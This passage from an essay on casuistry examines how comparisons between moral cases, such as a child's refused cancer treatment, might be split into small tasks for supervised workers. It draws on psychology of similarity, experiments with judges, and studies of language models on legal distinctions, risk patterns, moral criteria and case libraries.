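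Tversky wrote that people know a huge amount about any object, and that they extract a short list of relevant features from this knowledge when they have a particular task. His model starts from that list, and he did not claim to explain where the features come from. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, objects that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features in advance or without a context. This is a psychological version of Goodman's complaint about similarity. The objection doesn't undermine the vehicle experiment, since ordinary people evidently can list useful features of a bus, but they have seen many buses, and most people have never seen a case like Pamela's.

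The wording of the question also changes the weights. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. West and East Germany were picked over Ceylon and Nepal by 67 per cent of the first group as the more similar pair, and by 70 per cent of the second group as the more different pair. People knew more about the two Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more differences.

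A famous paradigm could have the same advantage in casuistry. If one worker looks for similarities between Pamela's case and a well-known one, and another looks for differences, both might find many. The supervisor should therefore ask for both, and should be suspicious if the better-known paradigm wins because its list is longer.

### How the other options change a comparison

Tversky argued that the salience of a feature depends on which other things people are considering. He asked participants which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. On his account, people tended to group Poland with Hungary, which left Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they grouped Norway with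 Sweden, which left Austria with Hungary.

If he was right, a worker can't judge how close Pamela's case is to the transfusion without knowing which other paradigms are available. But most of Sweden's drop could simply be votes that went to Norway. People who thought Austria was most like a Nordic country could choose only Sweden in the first set, but could choose either Sweden or Norway in the second. Sweden and Norway together got 40 per cent in the second set, not far below the 49 per cent that Sweden got alone in the first.

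Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations in four preregistered studies. They first asked participants to choose the most similar option, as Tversky had. They then asked participants to rank all the options, which shows whether someone still puts Sweden above Hungary when Norway is also on the list. The choices shifted in Tversky's direction overall, though less than in his experiments. In the rankings, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. There was still a shift of 17.5 percentage points in one of the four studies, in which Americans recruited online compared drawings of faces, so the effect may exist under some conditions.

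This suggests that one kind of context dependence is much weaker than textbook accounts of Tversky's work imply, which supports dividing comparisons into small tasks. It also suggests that supervisors should watch for split votes when they add a case. Suppose 40 of 100 workers think Pamela's case is closest to the Labrenz transfusion, and 60 think it is closest to the relapse. If the supervisor adds *Saikewicz*, which also favours refusal, the 60 might split evenly between the two refusals, and the transfusion would win with 40 votes to 30 each. Asking workers to rank the cases would prevent this.

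Tversky also found an effect of context that Evers and Lakens did not test. When people rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, their ratings were higher on average if the list mixed European pairs with American ones than if all the pairs came from one continent. Presumably, being European matters more when some of the countries aren't. A worker who rates one pair of cases on a scale from 1 to 20 may therefore give a different number from a worker who rates the same pair as part of a longer list, so a supervisor shouldn't add their numbers together.

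Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner argued in "Respects for Similarity" (1993) that comparing two things partly determines the respects in which people see them as alike. In one experiment, participants tended to describe an ambiguous drawing as having three prongs when they compared it with a drawing that clearly had three, and four when they compared it with one that clearly had four. This partly answers Goodman, because the comparison itself reduces the number of properties that people consider.

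It also suggests that the pair of cases is a more natural unit of work than the single case. In the design for Pamela's case, one paragraph about her is compared with all three paradigms. A describer thinking of the transfusion might honestly emphasise that treatment could save her, while one thinking of the relapse might emphasise how she would die without it. The supervisor could instead commission a separate description for each pair. More people would then have to read the whole file, but each worker judging a pair could still be given a short text.

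### Moral judgment as categorization

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people make moral judgments by placing an act in a category such as "morally wrong", with the same mental processes they use to sort anything else. On this account, people learn the categories through practice. A child told that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong may later group them together as causing harm. After enough repetition, the judgments become automatic and can look as though they follow rules, even if no rules produced them.

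This is a psychological counterpart of casuistry, and it should appeal to particularists. McHugh and colleagues stress that people categorise while pursuing a goal, and that the situation affects which properties they notice. Their evidence includes an experiment that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published in 1982. Participants read a sentence about a basketball and then said whether basketballs float. They answered faster when the sentence described someone using the basketball when a boat sank than when it described a basketball worn from use.

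Basketballs float in both cases, and the participants knew it. A supervisor could ask a worker who had never heard of the boat whether a basketball floats and expect the right answer. But the sinking boat makes floating come to mind, so someone who didn't know about the boat would have no reason to ask.

The theory also poses a problem for supervisors who want reasons. People sometimes insist that an act is wrong without being able to say why. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and it typically happens with harmless breaches of taboo. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to condemn such acts without ever hearing anyone discuss them. If so, a worker's firm verdict may reflect only what she has heard repeated, and there may be no reasoning for a supervisor to inspect.

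So far, this theory fits a range of findings, but an experiment on basketballs is rather indirect evidence about moral judgment. The theory also doesn't settle whether the context that changes people's judgments ought to change them.

### When the verdict changes the arguments

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) found that people change their opinions of separate arguments to fit the verdict they are approaching. They asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge an invented lawsuit. Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder in the software company Quest, had posted a gloomy message about the company on an online bulletin board for investors. The share price plunged and the company went bankrupt. Quest, which had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it, sued Smith for libel.

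The two sides disagreed about whether the message was well-founded, whether it had caused the collapse, why Smith had posted it, whether he had broken a company rule, and whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet. Quest compared the Internet to a newspaper, which was subject to libel law, while Smith compared it to a telephone system, which was not.

Holyoak and Simon first had the students rate each point in isolation, on a scale from −5 to 5, in short questions about other companies and people. The students then read the Quest case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith.

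| Average agreement with Quest's arguments | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The students had all read the same case, so the information in it can't explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions. Their views of the analogies also diverged. At first, both groups mildly agreed that the Internet was like a newspaper and like a telephone system. Afterwards, each group favoured the analogy that supported its verdict and rejected the other.

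Before students read the case, their opinions on the six points were almost unrelated. Afterwards, the average correlation among them was about 0.42. By the standard correction for correlated votes, six such ratings are worth about two independent ones. A reader who reports that six separate considerations all favour Quest may therefore have much less evidence than it seems. She may also be very confident, since three-quarters of the students gave their verdict one of the two highest confidence ratings, although the group had split almost in half.

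Delaying the verdict did not prevent the shift. Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait because another judge was about to rule in a related case. While they waited, the students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. Their ratings had already shifted, and did not shift significantly further after they gave a verdict. Telling workers to keep an open mind would therefore probably not be enough to get independent ratings. A supervisor would have to keep each worker from seeing the other arguments.

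In a later experiment, 64 students each read one of two versions of the case. In the first, Smith had a history of constructive criticism, and in the second, he had a history of harming and libelling companies. Of the students who read the first version, 28 per cent decided for Quest, compared with 78 per cent of those who read the second. Smith's history also affected students' ratings of whether his message was well-founded and whether it had caused the collapse.

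Some of this could be sensible, since Smith's message about Quest is more likely to be unfounded if he has lied about other companies. It is much harder to see why his character should affect whether the message caused the bankruptcy, and it has no bearing on whether the Internet is like a newspaper. Ratings of that analogy moved in the expected direction, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Simon and colleagues (2004) later summarised the experiment as showing a shift in all the other inferences, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the original results for the separate points support.

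The students then judged a dispute over bonuses at another company, in which the two sides again compared an Internet business to a newspaper or a telephone company. Those who had come to favour the newspaper analogy in the first case tended to favour it in the second, with a correlation of 0.45. This is a small example of Jonsen's kinetics, in which one judgment lends support to the next. It also points to a risk in reusing workers, because a worker who has just decided one case may carry an analogy into another without examining it again.

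### Judges, precedents and sympathetic defendants

Experienced judges, who might be more careful than students deciding an imaginary lawsuit for course credit, have shown a related weakness. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They varied the precedent and, separately, legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent was weak by design, but law professors who predicted the results still expected it to matter more than the defendant's characteristics.

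The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the decision against one defendant at a rate 45 percentage points higher than against the other. Spamann and Klöhn's working paper reports 32 judges, so the gap amounts to about seven judges. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the precedent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

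Those written reasons are a problem for process-based supervision, because someone who checked each judge's reasoning would have found a respectable legal argument and no sign of what had probably swayed the decision.

Later experiments support the finding about precedent better than the finding about sympathy. Spamann and colleagues gave a similar case to 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent (*Judges in the Lab*, 2021). Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges to decide a case about a car accident (*Law Matters*, 2022). They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did, so it is unclear how often sympathy sways judges. If neither the law nor sympathy explains most of the decisions, the judges may have been responding to the facts as a whole, as Weinreb's account of legal analogy would predict. These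 experiments did not test that explanation.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same appeal. The less experienced students behaved quite differently from the judges. They followed the precedent and were little influenced by sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Like the students, the model followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, and changing its instructions did not make it act more like the judges.

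A casuist could see practical wisdom in the judges' behaviour. They had decided many more cases than the students, and perhaps they had learned to give little weight to a weak precedent and much more to the person in front of them. A critic could reply that if the judges thought the defendant's character mattered, they should have said so. The critic has the better argument about this appeal, because Spamann and Klöhn chose characteristics that the law treats as irrelevant. In a moral case, though, a casuist often most wants to know the circumstances of the people involved. A hospital that hid everything sympathetic about Pamela from its workers would also hide how much pain she was in.

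### Whether to keep workers apart

Holyoak and Simon's results are a good reason to isolate workers. Someone who sees only the question about newspapers and telephones can't adjust her answer to suit a verdict about Smith. That may make her answer more reliable, even if she is less confident in it.

A supervisor who added up the isolated answers would usually have had almost no basis for deciding the lawsuit. Before reading the case, 85 per cent of the students had an average rating between −1 and 1, close to neutral. In one respect this favours isolation, because Holyoak and Simon had designed the case to be ambiguous, and a near-neutral response is arguably more accurate than the confident verdicts the students later gave.

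In the film reviews, by contrast, most of Ought's claims were plainly true or false to someone who had read the whole review, and judges went wrong because they hadn't. Context helped when it determined the answer, but mostly increased disagreement when it didn't. Whether Pamela's pain relief is relevant is more like a question about a film review, since anyone who knows how she would die without treatment can see why it matters. Choosing between two paradigms that fit her case about equally well may be more like the dispute between Quest and Smith.

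A supervisor will not always know which kind of question she has. She could find out by using the method of the good and bad Smiths. Two groups of workers would read versions of Pamela's whole case that differ in one fact, and say whether pain relief matters. If changing Pamela's father's denomination altered their answers, the context would be biasing them, and the supervisor could remove that fact from what the workers see. If their answers depended on how painful Pamela's death would be, they would be using the context properly, and the supervisor should keep that fact.

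The test works only for facts whose relevance people already agree on. Nobody thinks the church Pamela's father belonged to should matter when the question is about pain. But people disagree about whether a family's faith should count in deciding on treatment. If the workers' answers changed with the family's faith, the supervisor couldn't tell from the experiment whether she had found a bias or a moral reason.

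## Experiments with language models

A language model can judge the same case hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, which makes it convenient for experiments. The experiments that come closest to dividing the comparison of cases into small tasks are about law and business, where it is easier to agree on the right answer than in moral cases.

### Finding the distinctions that matter

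In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of invented trade-secrets cases. Each case was a list of four factors from CATO, the program that taught law students to argue. One case in each pair had already been decided, and the other was new. The models did three tasks, each with 253 pairs.

In the first task, the model listed the distinctions. These were the factors that favoured the precedent's winner but were missing from the new case, and those that favoured the loser but appeared only in the new case.

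In the second task, the model worked out how lawyers could use a single distinction. It used CATO's hierarchy, in which factors support broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. Suppose a company sues a former employee who knew the information was confidential, and the precedent, which another company lost, lacks that factor. The company's lawyer can emphasise the difference if nothing in the precedent supported the claim that the earlier defendant had notice. The employee's lawyer can play it down if something else in the precedent did support that claim.

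Both lawyers can be right, because one factor can support several concerns. The links between factors and concerns vary in strength, and a weak link doesn't count if another factor in the same case favours the other side and is strongly linked to the same concern. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't play it down. The third task was to find every significant distinction in a pair of cases.

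All six models listed the distinctions perfectly. The five that reason at length before answering were right about a single distinction 65 to 92 per cent of the time, but found the full set of significant distinctions in only 11 to 34 per cent of pairs. The sixth, a version of Qwen3 that answers without such reasoning, scored 30 per cent on single distinctions and zero on full sets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude, perhaps correctly, that current models struggle to combine several steps of reasoning. But this doesn't show that separate workers couldn't do the steps. In the third task, one model had to find the distinctions, judge each of them and report the significant ones in a single response. A response with one wrong factor scored zero, the same as a response with nothing right. A program produced the answer key by applying the rules for distinctions, support and significance one after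 another. So the task divides into small steps with a simple recombination rule, at least for a program that makes no mistakes.

### What separate answers would add up to

Suppose a supervisor sends each distinction to a separate model call, and a program collects the ones the model judges significant. GPT-5 judged a single distinction correctly 92.09 per cent of the time. If a pair has four distinctions and the errors are independent, it would judge all four correctly $0.9209^{4}$, or about 72 per cent, of the time. When GPT-5 did the whole task in one response, it was right 23 per cent of the time.

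| Model | Date of version | One distinction | Whole task in one response | Four separate answers (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 92% | 23% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | July 2025 | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | July 2025 | 30% | 0% | 1% |

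The predictions depend on the number of distinctions. The pair that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four, and pairs with randomly drawn factors would have between three and four on average. Even with eight, the most a pair could have, the prediction would be 52 per cent for GPT-5 and 29 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, still higher than their scores for the whole task. For the other three reasoning models, an average of five or six distinctions would be enough to explain the entire gap. The case for separate answers is therefore fairly strong for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but weak for the rest.

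A more serious worry is that the experimenters generated different pairs for each task. The distinctions in the third task may have been harder to judge than those in the second, in which case all the predictions are too high.

The assumption of independent errors probably makes the predictions too low. If a model's mistakes tend to fall in the same few pairs, fewer pairs contain a mistake. The scoring may also have made the predictions too low. Zhang and colleagues say they marked two answers about each distinction: whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether a lawyer could play it down. A model could get one of these wrong and still be right about significance. But in the prompt they print, they ask only whether the distinction is significant, so it is unclear how much this matters.

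A direct test would take little work. Someone could take the pairs from the third task, ask a model about each distinction in a separate call, and use a program to collect the answers.

Some of the errors look like slips. In one pair, gpt-oss-120b missed a link in the hierarchy between the defendant's use of invasive techniques and one of the legal issues, so it wrongly reported another factor as significant. A second worker checking only that factor might well have found the link. If all of GPT-5's errors were independent slips, five votes on each distinction would raise its predicted score from 72 to about 98 per cent. This would take 20 calls for a pair with four distinctions.

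Zhang and colleagues also report that models think for longer when they get the answer wrong. In the second task, GPT-5 produced about 45 per cent more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. A supervisor could treat a long response as a warning, much as the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi threw out long replies, although a long response may only mean that the question was hard. The pattern was also less consistent than the paper's title suggests, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned slightly less before its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks.

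All these models were more than a year old by October 2026, and newer ones may do much better. But higher scores wouldn't show whether a model can judge relevance in a moral case, because CATO's designers had already decided which factors matter and which concerns they support. The model only had to trace the links. Each call in the second task also included both cases in full, which was easy because together they had only eight factors. Pamela Hamilton's case would need a hierarchy like CATO's before a model could trace such links for her pain relief.

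### Checking a case one condition at a time

A model can miss more details in a longer case. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested whether making a model check a case step by step helps. They wrote ten cases about the use of AI in real estate, each 1,000 to 1,500 words long, and gave models a library of 87 risk patterns.

Each pattern was a generalisation from published incidents and research, with a list of conditions that make the harm possible. For example, the pattern for hidden discrimination has three conditions: the system uses information that correlates with characteristics such as race, it learned from data that reflect past inequality, and nobody has imposed a fairness constraint on it. The model had to choose the ten patterns that best fitted the case and rank them.

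In the simplest version, the model received the case and the library and made its choice. In the second, it also had instructions to think step by step. In the third, it first shortlisted 15 patterns by matching the library's conditions against the case. It then marked every condition of each shortlisted pattern as present, partly present or absent, quoting the case as evidence. Finally, it traced how the harm would come about in this case and listed the facts that made it more or less likely. In the fourth, the model took different roles in turn to propose patterns, challenge them, answer the challenges and settle on a ranking.

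An expert picked the five patterns that best fitted each case before seeing the results. The score was the share of those five that appeared among the model's ten. With three models and three repetitions of each case, there were 360 runs.

| Method | GPT-4o | Grok | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and library only | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| Instructions to think step by step | 44% | 57% | 47% |
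| Conditions checked one by one | 45% | 83% | No usable output |
| Debate between roles | 47% | 51% | 48% |

When Grok checked the conditions, it found about four of the expert's five patterns, compared with fewer than three when it had only the case and the library. General advice to think step by step helped little, so the improvement seems to come from the particular steps. The statistical tests somewhat overstate the certainty of the result, because they treat 30 runs on only ten cases as independent. But a gain of 30 percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

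The same steps did not help GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In all 30 runs, DeepSeek R1, from 2025, reasoned at such length that it ran out of space before producing its answer in the required format. This was a formatting failure, which separate calls for each pattern might have avoided. A supervisor who has found a good way to divide a comparison for one model would still need to test it on the next model.

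The debate failed because the sceptic kept demanding explicit evidence from the text, so the model dropped patterns whose conditions a reader had to infer. Something similar happened in Ought's experiment, where following the most sceptical judge meant rejecting most of the true claims. The file on the man with tuberculosis in the Bronx might include the cold room and the missing telephone but no statement that the hospital had treated him badly. A sceptic who insisted on a quotation would probably reject that conclusion.

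The expert was the paper's lead author, who had more than 20 years' experience in real estate. Another expert might have chosen five different patterns. After the runs, the expert reviewed 100 of the patterns that Grok had chosen by checking conditions, and accepted 59 fully and 22 in part. The reviewed patterns included good ones that were not among the expert's original five, so a model could score lower for choosing a good pattern that the expert had left out.

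The task was also to identify which risks applied, and nobody had to decide what to do about them. Even the discrimination pattern, which has obvious moral content, only required the model to judge whether discrimination was likely.

These results support breaking a comparison into explicit steps more than they support giving the steps to separate workers. Grok had the case available throughout, and nobody tested whether it could have checked each condition from a short extract. The quotations are still useful for supervision, because a person can dispute one condition without accepting or rejecting the whole ranking.

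McConomy and colleagues also describe related work in which the system incorporated the expert's corrections over several rounds. By the second round, the main source of error was overcorrection, with the expert and the system each adjusting too far in response to the other. A library of moral cases updated with its own recent verdicts could drift in the same way.

### Reading factors from inside a model

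Both experiments depended on someone first turning knowledge into a list, of factors in one and of risk patterns in the other. A model also has to recognise the listed items in ordinary prose. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs of this recognition inside three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B).

Zhang and Ashley used short passages that another language model had written. Nearly all were written to express one of CATO's 26 factors. In one passage, a company kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which expresses the factor for a lack of security measures. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a passage expressed a given factor, then tested it on passages it had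 not been trained on.

The classifier worked almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models. Given one passage with a factor and one without, it scored the first higher at least 99.8 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ashley also used a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate signals, and found that five well-chosen signals worked almost as well as the full set of activations.

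A classifier that only looked at words and pairs of words also did almost perfectly, so a model could be registering phrases such as "access controls" without representing the legal idea. Zhang and Ashley suggest a harder test with passages that use the same words but change the facts, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. The summary in which Pamela "does not want treatment" would make a good moral version of this test, since the important question is who said so.

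In Qwen3-1.7B, the same signal best showed both whether the defendant could have worked out the secret from the product and whether he had done so. A lawyer needs to keep these two factors apart. Moral judgment often depends on the same kind of distinction, such as whether a patient could have refused treatment or actually did.

Still, the method could eventually help with describing the case, the step that has been hardest to delegate. Zhang and Ashley propose checking whether a model that leaves a fact out of a summary had registered the fact when it read the file. If it had, the supervisor could ask it to rewrite the summary; otherwise, she would need a different reader. But this would work only for facts that someone had thought to train a classifier to find, and there is probably no classifier for whether a hospital room was cold.

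### Listing moral considerations

Somebody has to think of the considerations in a moral case first, because moral cases don't come with 26 factors. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared how well models and philosophers do this. They used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each dilemma, philosophers had written 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, such as whether it lists the people affected.

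When leading models wrote a free-form analysis of a dilemma, they met only about 70 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar suspected that this was partly because nobody tries to fit every relevant consideration into one essay. They therefore asked the models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. Another model judged how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each list.

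| Models | Dates | Philosophers' points covered by a list of criteria | Score for a free analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025–2026 | 84–89% | 68–72% |
| Four small models | 2023–2024 | 81–86% | 54–58% |

Models identified more relevant considerations when they only had to list them than when they had to write the whole analysis. The difference was greatest for the small models. This is some of the best evidence from moral cases that separating a step helps, and it suggests that a supervisor could give the listing to a cheap model and save the expensive one for something harder.

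A model with three billion parameters did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6, though, which is a little suspicious. This may be because many of the points are general enough to apply to almost any dilemma. Someone who has never heard of Pamela could guess that an analysis of a medical case should consider the patient's wishes and the risks of treatment. A longer list would also have an advantage in a test of how much it covers.

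The points that only one side made support this explanation. Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' lists with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. They found 5,748 points only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the philosopher's. But almost three-fifths of the models' extra points concerned practical advice, the framing of the problem or the limits of one's knowledge, compared with about a third of the philosophers'. The models' lists were much more likely to include requirements that an analysis connect its reasoning to its conclusion or present the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers' lists more often included effects on someone's career or reputation, effects on institutions, and general duties.

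Advice about how to reason is useful, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether one case is like another. A supervisor who asked a model what matters in Pamela's case and got the answer "separate facts from assumptions" would still need someone to point out the pain relief. The models did add some substantive points, including many more about deception and dignity than the philosophers made.

Zhu and Lazar also argued that the philosophers' criteria were often too demanding. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include, and by that standard, 44 per cent of the criteria needed rewriting. GPT-5.4 proposed the new versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. The 13 models' average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored about the same as GPT-5.4.

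Some of the original criteria were awkward, such as one that required a solution to be both "suitable and humane". Others required the writer to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the rest of the reasoning, and a casuist would probably want to keep those. It is much easier to check whether an analysis mentions Pamela's pain relief than whether it explains that the relief undermines the main argument for refusing treatment. If rewriting such a criterion removes the required explanation, the test becomes easier to divide among graders but no longer measures the judgment that was hard to divide.

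Zhu and Lazar take the higher scores as evidence that models can weigh considerations as well as list them, but this evidence is weak if each criterion covers only one consideration. Their point that the original benchmark had no human analyses for comparison is stronger. Philosophers writing essays under the same conditions might also meet only 60 or 70 per cent of the criteria, which would change how the models' scores should be interpreted.

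### Irrelevant details

A model that can list general considerations may still be misled by the details of a particular story. Lazar studied this problem earlier with Daniel Kilov, Aaron Snoswell and others in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, judges rated the models' moral reasoning at human level or better under favourable conditions, but morally irrelevant factors could shift the models' judgments in ways that are hard to defend. Zhu and Lazar also cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues, who found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

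These findings are another reason to give workers short extracts. A worker who has to say whether chemotherapy would relieve Pamela's pain doesn't need to read her father's plea to the court, and may answer more reliably without it. But whoever prepares the extract has to read the plea and decide it is irrelevant. If the same model does both jobs, the plea may influence what the model leaves out.

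Zhu and Lazar accept that a model may write good criteria and still fail in messier settings, where it has to identify what matters on its own. Their experiment used carefully written dilemmas, which presumably contain far fewer irrelevant details than a hospital file.

### Building a library of cases

Developers could also prepare for such settings by collecting decided cases to guide a model. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build this kind of collection, using legal advice as an example. They wanted cases to supplement the general principles that developers already used.

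They began with 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system, many from an online forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company says he collects and sells users' data and asks what his legal strategy should include. An AI system could respond in at least five ways. It could warn that the question breaks its rules, refuse and recommend a lawyer, give general advice, give a specific answer with facts, or ask for more information.

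In August 2023, twenty legal experts met online in six small groups to discuss which responses would be appropriate and what this depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether children played its games, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, and whether its advertisers collected data too. Feng and colleagues call these facts the key dimensions of the case.

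GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, then wrote new versions of each case by changing one dimension. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it independently, and in a third they shared it with the company. Finally, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was. They could also edit the cases, since a case makes a poor precedent if it lacks important details or if people don't care much about the outcome.

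This divides the work differently from the design for Pamela's case. The experts decide what is relevant, a model does the writing, and ordinary people give the verdicts. Each of these people sees a whole case, which is possible because a case is only a paragraph long.

Changing one dimension at a time keeps the library small, but it can miss combinations. Suppose the model starts from Ana's paradigm, in which Ben is sober and wants to drive. Changing only his sobriety produces a drunk man who wants to drive, and changing only his purpose produces a sober man who wants his coat. The model never produces the drunk man who wants his coat, the case that shows drunkenness can count in favour of handing over the keys.

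Including every combination would greatly increase the number of cases. If each of the 33 starting cases had five dimensions with three versions of each, changing one dimension at a time would produce at most 495 new cases, while combining them all would produce 8,019. A member of the public could add the drunk man and his coat by editing one of the other cases, but only if she thought of the combination.

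Feng and colleagues point out that developers could move such a library of cases between models, because they don't have to train it into a particular one. Chen and Zhang's work on case law grounding gives more direct evidence that cases can guide a model. Precedents guided language models better than written guidelines did, but the improvement was clear only when the precedents settled the decision.

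### Which similarities a model will learn

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo compares this approach with training on principles. His main example of the latter is Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic that uses a written list of principles to guide a model's training. In one Anthropic experiment, the only principle was roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model detected harmful responses better than one trained on people's ratings, but more specific principles gave the developers more control over particular kinds of behaviour.

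The trouble with such a general principle is that the model's interpretation of it depends on its training data. Cases are supposed to make the meaning more definite. A model given many decisions about the internet in which people treat children differently from adults may learn that age matters there, and apply this to a decision that nobody has made before.

But the model still has to learn which similarities explain the decisions. Suppose a developer gives it three cases from the discussion of Pamela's treatment. The court ordered treatment in the Labrenz transfusion case and in Pamela's own case, but in the imagined relapse the parents may refuse it. A casuist would explain these verdicts by the chance of success and the amount of suffering. But the parents objected on religious grounds only in the first two cases, so the model could fit all three verdicts equally well by learning to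 overrule religious parents.

The developer could rule out the wrong pattern by adding two versions of a case that differ only in the parents' religion and have the same verdict. Feng and colleagues' method would produce such a pair if an expert had named religion as a dimension. If no expert had, the cases in the library would fit either pattern, and the developer might not find out which one the model had learned until a religious family came to the hospital.

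Caputo objects to giving experts this job, since the public might think that other dimensions matter. He suggests that the public first choose principles such as fairness, and that a model then generate difficult cases to test what people mean by them. People would say whether each case was a true example of the principle and explain their answer. If people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict, they would have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo also wants the public to discuss which similarities the model should use when it extends its cases to a new situation.

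This would give more people a say, but they might notice fewer of the dimensions that matter. Few game players would think to ask whether an advertiser shares its data with the company, and most people know too little about bone cancer to ask the right questions. A hospital would probably want doctors to propose the dimensions, and patients and families to add to them.

More examples would help only up to a point. Caputo argues that a model that had to learn every relevant dimension from examples alone would need a library covering almost every possible situation, which isn't feasible. When he wrote, nobody had yet trained a model with this team's method, and he has since begun working with the team.

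Even without inspecting a guided model's training, a hospital could use a matched pair of cases to check whether the model had learned to overrule religious parents. It would ask the model for a verdict on Pamela's case as it stands, then on the same case with parents who refuse for a non-religious reason.
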